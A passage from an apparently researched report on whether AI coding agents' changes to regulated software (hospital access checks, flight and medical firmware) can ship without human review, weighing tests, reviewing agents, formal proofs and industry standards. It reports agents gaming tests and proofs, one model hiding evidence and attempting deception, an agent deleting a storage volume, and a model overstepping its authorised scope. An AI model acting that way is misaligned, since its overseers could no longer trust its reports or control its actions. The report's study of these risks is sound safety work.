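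The order also contains an example of approval without examination. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification of the firm's trading controls. The rule required a statement that the controls complied with it, but the document stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive didn't notice. Eight senior employees had already signed a supporting report with a similar error. All nine believed the firm complied, but the SEC found that it did not. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

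### Faults that nobody reports

At PocketOS, SaaStr and Knight, limiting what the software could do would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage, while reading new code more closely would probably have changed little. These cases don't show that regulated firms can stop reading code, because they became public through damage that was visible within minutes, when a database disappeared or a broker bought billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

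The altered access check in the hospital system would not be detected this way. An agent with narrow permissions could submit the change, and a manager could properly release it to every server, without triggering an automatic stop. Finding the fault would still require someone to read the change or a test that attempts the forbidden access. News reports provide very little evidence of how often reviewers catch such faults, because faults caught in review never become incidents and those that everybody misses may never become known.

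A firm can't substitute one safeguard for another, but it can use limits to reduce the number of decisions that need human approval. If a hospital supplier gives its agents no credentials for the live database, nobody has to approve their deletions there one at a time. If every deletion by staff waits 48 hours, a mistaken one does little harm. A delay like this doesn't protect against disclosure, so the supplier needs to either block agents from sending patient data outside the system or require a person to approve each transfer.

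The supplier's reviewers can then spend their time on changes to what the software does with patient data. He and colleagues advise firms to set targets for the amount and depth of review, decide in advance which changes may skip it, and track the code that people no longer read. A hospital supplier could track such code by listing every file that controls who may open a record, with the date a person last examined it. If agents have changed a file forty times since then, somebody should read the whole file.

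## Whether machine checks can replace a human reader

A supplier whose reviewers can't read every change could have machines check the rest. Tests run the code on chosen inputs, a reviewing agent reads it, and a formal proof shows mathematically that it meets a written specification. Any of these might catch the `or` in the hospital's access check more reliably than a tired colleague. Each can also pass a faulty change, and researchers have measured some of the ways this happens.

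### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent told to make the tests pass can write code that works, but it can also copy the expected answers into the code, rewrite the tests, or find the answers somewhere it wasn't supposed to look. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking, and StrongDM's `return true` is the simplest example. Suppose the tests for the hospital's access check try three clinicians against five patient records. An agent could store the right answer for each of those fifteen combinations and allow every other request, and the test report would be the same as for a correct check.

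METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

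| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it believes that prompts and task wording also affect the rate, so a firm's own agents may cheat more or less. But a firm that checks only whether the tests passed is using the method in the last row of the table, which makes the model look more than twenty times as capable as the method in the first row does.

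Blatant cheating is fairly easy to detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems in an environment where they could easily copy in the answers or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly. The paper compared three ways of detecting this: tests the agent had never seen, a language model that judged the code, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little. Any model that read the code would notice a table of fifteen stored answers.

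Larger programs are harder to check. *SpecBench* (2026) sets agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests that try each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. The difference between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points each time the code doubles.

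*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an agent working honestly could also produce it by building every feature properly and failing to make them work together. A hospital would have the same problem either way. One test might confirm that a clinician can open her patient's record, and another that moving to a different ward removes her from the treating team, but neither would reveal that she keeps access if she moves while the record is open.

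Tests that agents write are also weaker evidence than they appear. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes test suites that mirrored the errors of the model that wrote them. If an agent overlooks transfers between wards when it writes the access check, it may overlook them again in the tests. Tests can also reject good code, as some in SWE-bench Verified did. According to OpenAI, the tests in a pull request can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular solution.

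### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

METR (2026) estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 agent pull requests, nearly all of which had passed those tests. To measure how consistent such decisions are, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They would have merged 68% of the human-written ones, and METR adjusted its estimate to account for this.

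Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejection rate isn't a fault rate. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. But the maintainers rejected other changes because they judged that the change didn't fix the reported bug or broke something else, which the tests had missed. A hospital supplier would want a human reader to catch faults like these.

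Maintainers accepted 68% of the changes that somebody on the same project had previously approved, so a single person's approval is an inconsistent check too.

### What reviewing agents catch

The most useful evidence on review by agents comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, in which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had agents review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the bugs before the merge, and the other 500 were found afterwards.

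The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that had been caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later, counting only its first five findings per review. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The best model's average over both groups rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% by July.

These results give a rough value for *q*, the chance that a person catches a fault the agents missed. The agent missed about 281 of the 1,000 bugs. Human reviewers had caught 102 of those, or 36%, so people and the agent together would have found 82.1% of the total. The earlier example assumed that a review cost $50, one change in 10,000 contained a serious fault, and *q* was 50%. Review then broke even if a serious fault caused $1 million in harm. With *q* at 36%, the break-even point rises to about $1.4 million. The true *q* may well be lower, because the sample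 leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found. The sample also includes all kinds of bugs, and *q* might differ for serious ones.

Agents did better on severe bugs than on minor ones. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reader can't see in the changed lines. The second weakness matters most in company code. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two large private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%, and only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. An agent would have a fair chance of catching `or` in an access check, but a smaller chance of catching that a data object defined elsewhere contains patients' email addresses. Agents also seldom ran the code they were reviewing, and some accepted misleading descriptions of the change.

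Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *CR-Bench-v2*, where the best systems found about a third of known defects. They conclude that agents should assist human reviewers but shouldn't decide what merges. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of models and bugs. GPT-5-mini, which both teams tested, caught 33.7% of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4% of the bugs that Yang's team classed as found after merging. Claude Opus 5 caught nearly twice as many of those post-merge bugs, so the one-third figure is out of date for the strongest agents.

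In the same study, Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that chose a reviewing agent because its comments seemed helpful could end up with one that misses most defects.

Even the 71.9% result doesn't show how well an agent would work as a gate, because every pull request in the benchmark contained a bug and so it didn't measure how often the agent would object to sound code. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per review, so if any one of them could block a merge, very little might ship. If only its top finding counted, it would catch 48.3% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 36.2% of the rest.

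### Errors that author and reviewer share

Monperrus wants an independent agent to review the first agent's work, and how much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% remain and the reviewer has added nothing. In between, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *φ* (zero for independence, one for complete overlap), the share that both miss is

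*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*).

If *m* is 10% and *φ* is 0.3, this comes to 3.7%. So a fairly modest correlation leaves nearly four times as many faults as there would be with no correlation.

The results in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) imply a similar value of *φ*. The experiment used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, all written in Korean by a Claude model. A fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two fresh sessions of the Claude model. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, so their misses had a correlation of about 0.31.

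A different model therefore helped, but both reviewers still missed 65 errors. Some of the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Song also matched findings to errors automatically, without checking the matches by hand. Most other runs of the same combination scored lower.

The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.17 between human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 in Yang and colleagues' data. The two experiments used very different material, and any bugs that nobody has found would raise the 0.17. Still, the result suggests that a human reviewer may be worth having even when she catches fewer bugs than a second model would, because she tends to miss different ones.

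Better models may share more of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. Multiple-choice questions are very different from code review, but the result casts doubt on whether shared mistakes will disappear as models improve.

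Studies of N-version programming show similar overlap in code. In this method, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs by 27 programmers failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Agents built on many models and working in three programming languages produced 48 versions that passed 200 screening tests.

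In a test on a million random inputs, at least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometry mistake. The specification asked about the smallest circle that could contain three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line. Agents from different companies made this error in all three languages.

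Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version, but voting couldn't remove an error that most of the group shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit when they tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference. A firm that creates five reviewers by giving one model five sets of instructions may therefore get much the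 same opinion five times, although Nogueira and colleagues measured errors in writing code, not in reviewing it.

Firms most need to know how well machine review works when one model writes code, another reviews it, and nothing else checks either of them. None of the papers covered by *The Specification as Quality Gate* measured this.

### What a proof establishes

A test covers the inputs that somebody chose, whereas a formal proof covers every input the specification allows. Someone first writes the specification in a mathematical language. A person or an agent then writes the code and an argument that it always meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of the argument. For the hospital's access check, the specification might be:

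for every user *u* and record *r*, the check allows *u* to open *r* only if *u* is a clinician and *u* belongs to the team treating the patient in *r*.

If the code contains `or`, no valid proof exists, because a clinician from another ward is a counterexample. A confident comment or misleading description doesn't affect the checker's result. Neither does having the same model write both the code and the proof, so the checker avoids most of the problem of shared errors.

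Agents can now produce verified code, at least for small programs. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, which contains 12,504 formal specifications. They asked ordinary language models to write code and a proof that would pass an automated checker. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification; 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and 27% in Lean, a language widely used for mathematical proofs. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of them, and newer models probably do better.

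Success rates like these would be alarming in a reviewing agent, because a bug it misses may harm a patient. They matter less when a model is writing proofs. If the model can't find a proof, the checker rejects its attempt, the faulty code doesn't ship, and the firm loses some time and money on computing.

The proof doesn't show that the specification is right. If the specification has "or" where the hospital needed "and", the checker would accept a faulty program. An access check that refuses everyone would also satisfy the version above, but it would lock doctors out in an emergency. The specification therefore has to state when the check must allow access as well as when it must refuse. The version above also doesn't require a log of who opened each record, so an agent could leave out the log and still produce a valid proof.

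Proofs depend on assumptions as well. The hospital's proof assumes that the list of treating teams is current and that the database returns the requested record. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs caused by false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code. A proof that an infusion pump's rate never exceeds the drug's limit assumes that somebody entered the right limit. It wouldn't normally cover a screen animation that delays the motor.

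An agent may also cheat on a proof. Proof languages let the writer mark a step as assumed and fill it in later, and an agent could leave the difficult step as an assumption. The firm must set the checker to reject proofs with such steps, and must stop the agent from weakening the specification to make its code pass.

When code is proved to follow its access rules, a reviewer can read one page of rules instead of a thousand lines of code, and needs to reread it only when the rules change. If 400 changes a week pass the checker without altering the rules, she has good reason to believe that none of them has opened the records to the wrong clinicians. This is probably the strongest case for shipping changes to a regulated system unattended, but it covers only the properties that somebody has specified and proved.

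### How much a clean record establishes

A firm might reasonably care more about whether the checks have let anything through than about how they work. As explained earlier, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* changes without a failure is about 3/*n*. The table also shows how long it would take to build such a record at 400 changes a week.

| Clean changes | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time at 400 a week |
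|---|---|---|
| 671 (Vercel's trial) | 0.45%, or 0.6% by Vercel's method | under two weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 17 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | over 14 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 144 years |

If one of *n* changes has failed, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about 4.7 million changes.

The missile program shows how little a short test record proves. One version passed all 200 screening tests and then failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, a rate of just over 1%. The screening worked properly, but 200 clean tests only rule out failure rates above about 1.5%. A program that fails 1% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests.

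In 1993, two papers made this argument about software that people's lives depend on. One was by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and the other was by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London. Both considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours of operation. By the same rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another thousand, if nobody knows anything else about it.

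A manufacturer with 100,000 infusion pumps in constant use would accumulate three billion hours in about three and a half years. But patients would be the test subjects, and any firmware update that could affect dosing would reset the count.

Combining several versions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. If just 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can assume independence at such low rates, and that confirming it would take as much testing as the firm was trying to avoid. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that the same is true of agents.

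Such software may still be safe, but the evidence has to come largely from elsewhere, such as proofs, the design of the system and the way the team built it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even these could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

### Whether agents stay within their authorised scope

Tests, reviews and proofs examine the changes an agent submits. They offer little protection against other actions that nobody asked the agent to take. At PocketOS, for example, an agent deleted a storage volume during a routine task.

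METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as cheat. OpenAI told METR about attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence, and about a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR published under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, but says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

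These incidents are another reason to be careful about letting agents review code. Correlated errors are accidental, but a coding agent that can message its reviewer could deliberately ask it to ignore a problem. A hospital supplier can block most such messages, but the pull request itself could still contain a prompt injection.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The decision is evidence that a developer can find the problem before release, though not that it finds every case. It also doesn't show how often older models overstep in ordinary programming work.

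A hospital supplier has fewer ways to study a model than the company that built it, so the supplier should enforce the limits outside the model. The agent that writes the access check should not have permission to change the hidden tests, the specification or the pipeline that runs the checks. A person should approve any change to these.

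## What aviation, car and medical-device standards require before release

Industries that build safety-critical software decided how much checking it needs long before coding agents existed. Aircraft makers mostly follow DO-178C, car makers ISO 26262 and medical-device makers IEC 62304. All three standards require evidence that the code does what it should, but none requires a person to read every line. The aviation and car standards also limit which tools can supply that evidence without a check on their output.

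### How aviation sets the amount of checking

RTCA, an American standards body, wrote the airborne software standard DO-178C jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which is still in force, accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also accepts DO-178C, and lets a firm use another method if it ensures equivalent software safety and the agency approves it. A firm could therefore propose that agents release flight software that no human has read, but it would first have to persuade the regulator that this was as safe.

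Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which sets how much evidence the firm must provide.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Met with independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
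| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or inconvenience | 26 | 2 | No coverage rule |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No coverage rule |

In DO-178C, an objective is something the firm must demonstrate, such as that the source code complies with its requirements. An objective "with independence" must be verified by someone other than the author. Level A, which covers the most dangerous software, differs from Level C mainly in requiring more independent checking. The number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, but the number that need independence rises from 5 to 30. The standard also lets a tool replace the second person if the firm is entitled to trust the tool.

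The firm must also link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and be able to follow those links in both directions. If an agent fixes a cockpit display and adds a logging routine that nobody requested, the engineers have to justify or remove the routine because it isn't linked to any requirement. An agent can generate thousands of links in minutes, but somebody still has to check that each linked line satisfies its requirement. Links also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote, such as the one for an access log in the hospital example.

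### What the coverage rules catch

Suppose flight software may deploy an engine's thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground `and` the pilot has pulled the lever. An agent changes the `and` to `or`.

At Level C, a single test with the wheels down and the lever pulled can run the relevant statement. At Level B, a tester could add a case with the aircraft in the air and the lever untouched, so that the decision is true in one test and false in the other. The faulty code passes both tests because `and` and `or` give the same result when the conditions are both true or both false.

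Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. They must therefore include one case where the lever is pulled while the aircraft is in the air and one where the lever is untouched while it is on the ground. The faulty code deploys the reversers in both cases, so it fails both tests. The rule catches this kind of mistake more reliably than a reviewer nearing the end of a long diff.

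Testing works only if the expected results come from the requirements. An agent that ran its new code and recorded the output as the expected result would reach full coverage and pass every test, even if the code was wrong. DO-178C guards against this by having engineers derive the tests from the requirements and use coverage only to find what those tests missed.

The standard has no shorter process for changes that look harmless. A firm that modifies older, FAA-approved software must analyse what the change affects and which checks to repeat, and summarise the results in its certification documents. An aircraft maker must justify leaving part of the software unchecked, whereas Vercel's classifier defaults to LOW. The same circular recommends a way to verify the part number of software after it is loaded onto equipment already installed in an aircraft. Knight Capital had no check of this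 kind on its eighth server.

### When a tool has to earn trust

Firms already automate much of this work. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, a firm that uses a tool to meet a DO-178C objective and doesn't verify the tool's output must qualify the tool. Qualification means gathering evidence that the tool is dependable, under a companion document called DO-330. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the committee wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, but that a tool had to be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaced.

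How much evidence the firm needs depends on what the tool could do wrong. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks something, and the firm drops other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
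| It only replaces the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent that writes Level A software would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its code. The agent's developer would have to write requirements covering all of its functions, test it against them, and define how it responds to each kind of failure so that it doesn't produce wrong output. No language model developer could do this at present, because the model learned its behaviour from data and there is no list of what it should produce for every possible request.

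The firm can avoid the problem by verifying the code instead, and treat the agent like a new programmer whose work others check.

An agent that reviews code has to meet less strict requirements. At TQL-5, the firm states what it needs the tool to do and tests the tool in the setting where it will run, largely without examining its internal workings. A firm might try this for one narrow task, such as checking code against a house style. It could even argue from Yang and colleagues' results that a strong agent finds most known bugs, since the agent is being compared with a fallible person. But it would need figures for its own code and would have to explain why the agent sometimes gives two different verdicts on the same file.

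The requirements are stricter if the firm argues that engineers can skip some of the tests because the agent has reviewed the code. At Levels A and B, the agent then needs TQL-4, which calls for a description of everything the tool does and more detail about its architecture. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, so removing one because of a tool requires more confidence in that tool.

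### A model that changes every few months

Qualification applies to one version of a tool in one setting. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) lists what must stay the same for a firm to reuse a qualification without further work: the tool's version, the requirements for the tool, the qualification level, the supporting records and the operating environment. If the tool changes, the firm must analyse which earlier evidence still holds and renew the rest. The burden of proving that the old and new situations are equivalent is on the firm, not the regulator.

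Keeping conventional tools qualified after updates is already difficult. ESBMC is a program that searches software for errors by mathematical reasoning. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, warns that each release that changes its capabilities may need requalification. Its developers can at least list the parts they changed. When a company retrains a language model, all its numerical weights may change, and nobody can identify the kinds of code on which it will behave as before, so the company would probably have to repeat all its tests.

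If requalification took six months and the vendor withdrew each model after a year, the firm could use each version for only six months. Changing the agent's standing instructions might also require requalification, because they affect its output. The firm could keep a frozen copy of an openly released model on its own machines and give up later improvements. The version would then stay the same, but the model would still lack complete requirements.

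For now, the sensible arrangement under DO-178C is to have an unqualified agent write the code and have people and qualified conventional tools check it. Whether a human must read a change then depends on whether qualified tools can meet every applicable objective. A proof checker can do so for requirements written mathematically, as DO-178C's formal methods supplement allows. Deciding whether code satisfies a requirement written in English still mostly takes a person.

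### Cars and medical devices

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 reaches a similar result for cars by a different method. Firms rate hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D by how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. For each software tool, they then consider whether a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If so, they judge how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the error.

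The answers determine a tool confidence level. A tool is at level 1, and needs no qualification, if it can do no such harm or if the firm can be highly confident of catching its errors. Medium confidence puts it at level 2, and anything less at level 3. A coding agent can introduce errors, so its level depends on how well the firm checks its code. With thorough tests and careful inspection, it could stay at level 1. If the firm removes the human reader and can't show that the remaining checks are as good, the same agent moves to level 2 or 3 and needs qualification.

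*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes using AI tools to write the code, create the tests and carry out reviews. The firm would classify each tool and validate the results with static analysis (examining code without running it) and coverage measurements. Neither method would detect a mistaken `or` that compiles cleanly and runs during the tests, so the proposal still depends on the tests having correct expected results.

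ISO 26262 also comes close to requiring that a person review the code. For ASIL B to D, it highly recommends formal inspection as one way to verify each unit of code, but a firm can choose other methods if it gives a rationale.

Car makers have long shipped code that no person wrote. An engineer draws a control system as a diagram that a computer can simulate, and a conventional generator translates it into C. ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing of this code, according to MISRA (2025), an industry consortium that publishes coding guidelines. Engineers run the same test cases on the diagram and the generated code and compare the results. They cannot run a prompt written in English, so they cannot test code generated from one this way. If a firm gave its agent an executable diagram as the specification, it could use the same test and would have a much better case for leaving the code unread.

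IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, classifies medical software by the harm it could contribute to. Class C covers death or serious injury, and Class B covers lesser injury. Software is Class A if it can't lead to an unacceptable risk once the manufacturer has taken into account protections outside the software. The infusion pump's dose check would normally be Class C, so the manufacturer must document a detailed design for every software unit. A mechanical limit on the flow might justify a lower class. The standard has no equivalent of DO-330's qualification levels.

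The medical-device standard lets a manufacturer change controlled software only in response to a change request that has already been approved. An agent that noticed an error alert and repaired a pump's firmware without such a request would break this rule. But the person who approves a request to "fix the late alarm" hasn't seen the code for the fix, so the rule controls which work the agent does more than the quality of that work.

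American law lets the FDA approve a class of changes to a medical device in advance, without examining each one. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a plan with its device that sets out what may change and how the firm will test it. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new application, though the manufacturer must still test each one as the plan describes.

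### MISRA's rule for AI-written code

MISRA's guidelines ban constructs in C and C++ that programmers misread or that the languages leave undefined. The guidelines are somewhat lenient with code from conventional generators. Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* quotes Jill Britton of the toolmaker Perforce, who explains that code no human will ever read or modify needn't follow rules such as the one against confusing the letter l with the digit 1.

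DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, an announcement from another toolmaker, reports that the latest guidelines treat AI-generated code like handwritten code and advise against applying the relaxed rules to it. According to Parasoft, this is because AI code lacks the deterministic guarantees of a generator that works from a model of the system. An agent's code must therefore stay readable to people, even at a firm where nobody plans to read it.

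Models followed the rules poorly in early tests. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write C++ code that calculates checksums, which detect corrupted data, and to comply fully with MISRA. None of the programs complied. They were 52 to 69 lines long and had between 13 and 67 violations each. These counts are only a rough guide to quality, because the program with the fewest violations didn't compile and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. When Umer pointed out one violation, ChatGPT corrected it.

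The experiment used one prompt, models from early 2025 and the 2008 edition of the rules. A later preprint, *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, tested four models on 26 tasks against the 2023 edition and reports that reduction. The violation rate matters less than it seems, because a static analyser finds violations easily and an agent can keep revising until none remain. A program that obeys every MISRA rule can still behave dangerously, for example by deploying an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight.

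### The pilot at AUMOVIO

Researchers at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a German car-parts maker, have tried out a coding assistant designed around these demands. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes its three separate tools, called generate, edit and verify. Most coding agents decide when to check their own work. With this assistant, developers can also run verify on any code themselves, because the model that wrote a function is poorly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny.

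Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks on their own production projects. In a survey afterwards, verify was narrowly the most-used tool, with four of ten selections to three each for generate and edit, but nobody logged actual use. Developers reported running verify on human-written code as well. Four of the nine used the assistant daily and four rarely, and only one said that its output always conformed to the rules. The study is better evidence that some engineers want such a tool than that it makes their code safer.

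The checkers that scored the code search its text for patterns that AUMOVIO's engineers consider important, such as testing that a pointer is valid before using it. On 574 functions in C, the best model configuration averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules per function, while AUMOVIO's own production code averaged 2.45. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the model writes better code, because engineers often leave out a local check when another part of the program already guarantees the condition, which a pattern search can't detect. The model adds checks everywhere, which improves its score but uses memory and makes timing harder to analyze. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's own architecture, human code scored best.

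The researchers didn't measure whether the C functions compiled, passed tests or met their requirements. If AUMOVIO had let agents merge whatever scored better than its engineers' code, it would have accepted most of these functions without knowing whether they worked. The researchers want qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produces. If verify is only available on demand, a busy developer can skip it as easily as an agent can, so a firm would need to run it on every change before release.

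### Who signs

Under these standards, a signature usually covers a version of a product. ISO 26262 calls for release documents with the name and signature of the person responsible. European medical-device law requires a named person to sign the declaration that a device conforms. It also requires manufacturers to have a qualified person who ensures that devices are checked before release. In American aviation, the FAA or someone acting for it determines that the software complies.

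One signature can therefore cover hundreds of changes, most of which the signer has never seen. The signer relies on the supporting reviews, test results and traceability links. If agents produced all of that evidence and no person or qualified tool checked it, the human approval would be only a formality.

### Delegated approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

American law also lets the FAA authorise private individuals and companies to approve work on its behalf, because the agency can't examine every detail of every aircraft. At Boeing, selected employees made findings for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. The argument for this resembles the one for using AI agents as reviewers, which is that there is too much to check and the delegate knows the product better than an outsider does.

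Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later reported that key FAA certification engineers hadn't known about the revision.

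Reading the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the software did what Boeing had specified. The mistakes were in the specification and the safety analysis. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", based on assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. That rating corresponds to Level C in DO-178C. If the initial hazard rating is too low, every later check can comply with the standard and still be too light. A model that rates changes HIGH or LOW could cause the same problem.

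An international team of regulators found in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. The team also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that some delegates had known of safety problems and not told the FAA. It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding delegates perceived potential undue pressure.

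The inquiries didn't all blame delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue with improvements. The FAA had relied on delegates for decades while flying became very safe, and its own engineers might have accepted the same assumptions about pilots.

An agent can't be pressured with the loss of a salary, but the team whose release it judges may be able to rewrite its instructions or raise its risk threshold, and a team behind schedule has a reason to do so. A pump maker that let an agent approve changes would need to have people outside the project control those settings. It would also need someone to reassess the whole function whenever changes extended what that function could do, because MCAS became dangerous through revisions that different people each saw only in part.

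A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve individual delegates and to review certain safety-critical design features before it delegates findings about them. The law also bars companies from interfering with delegates. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish a delegate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

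## What finance and data rules require before release

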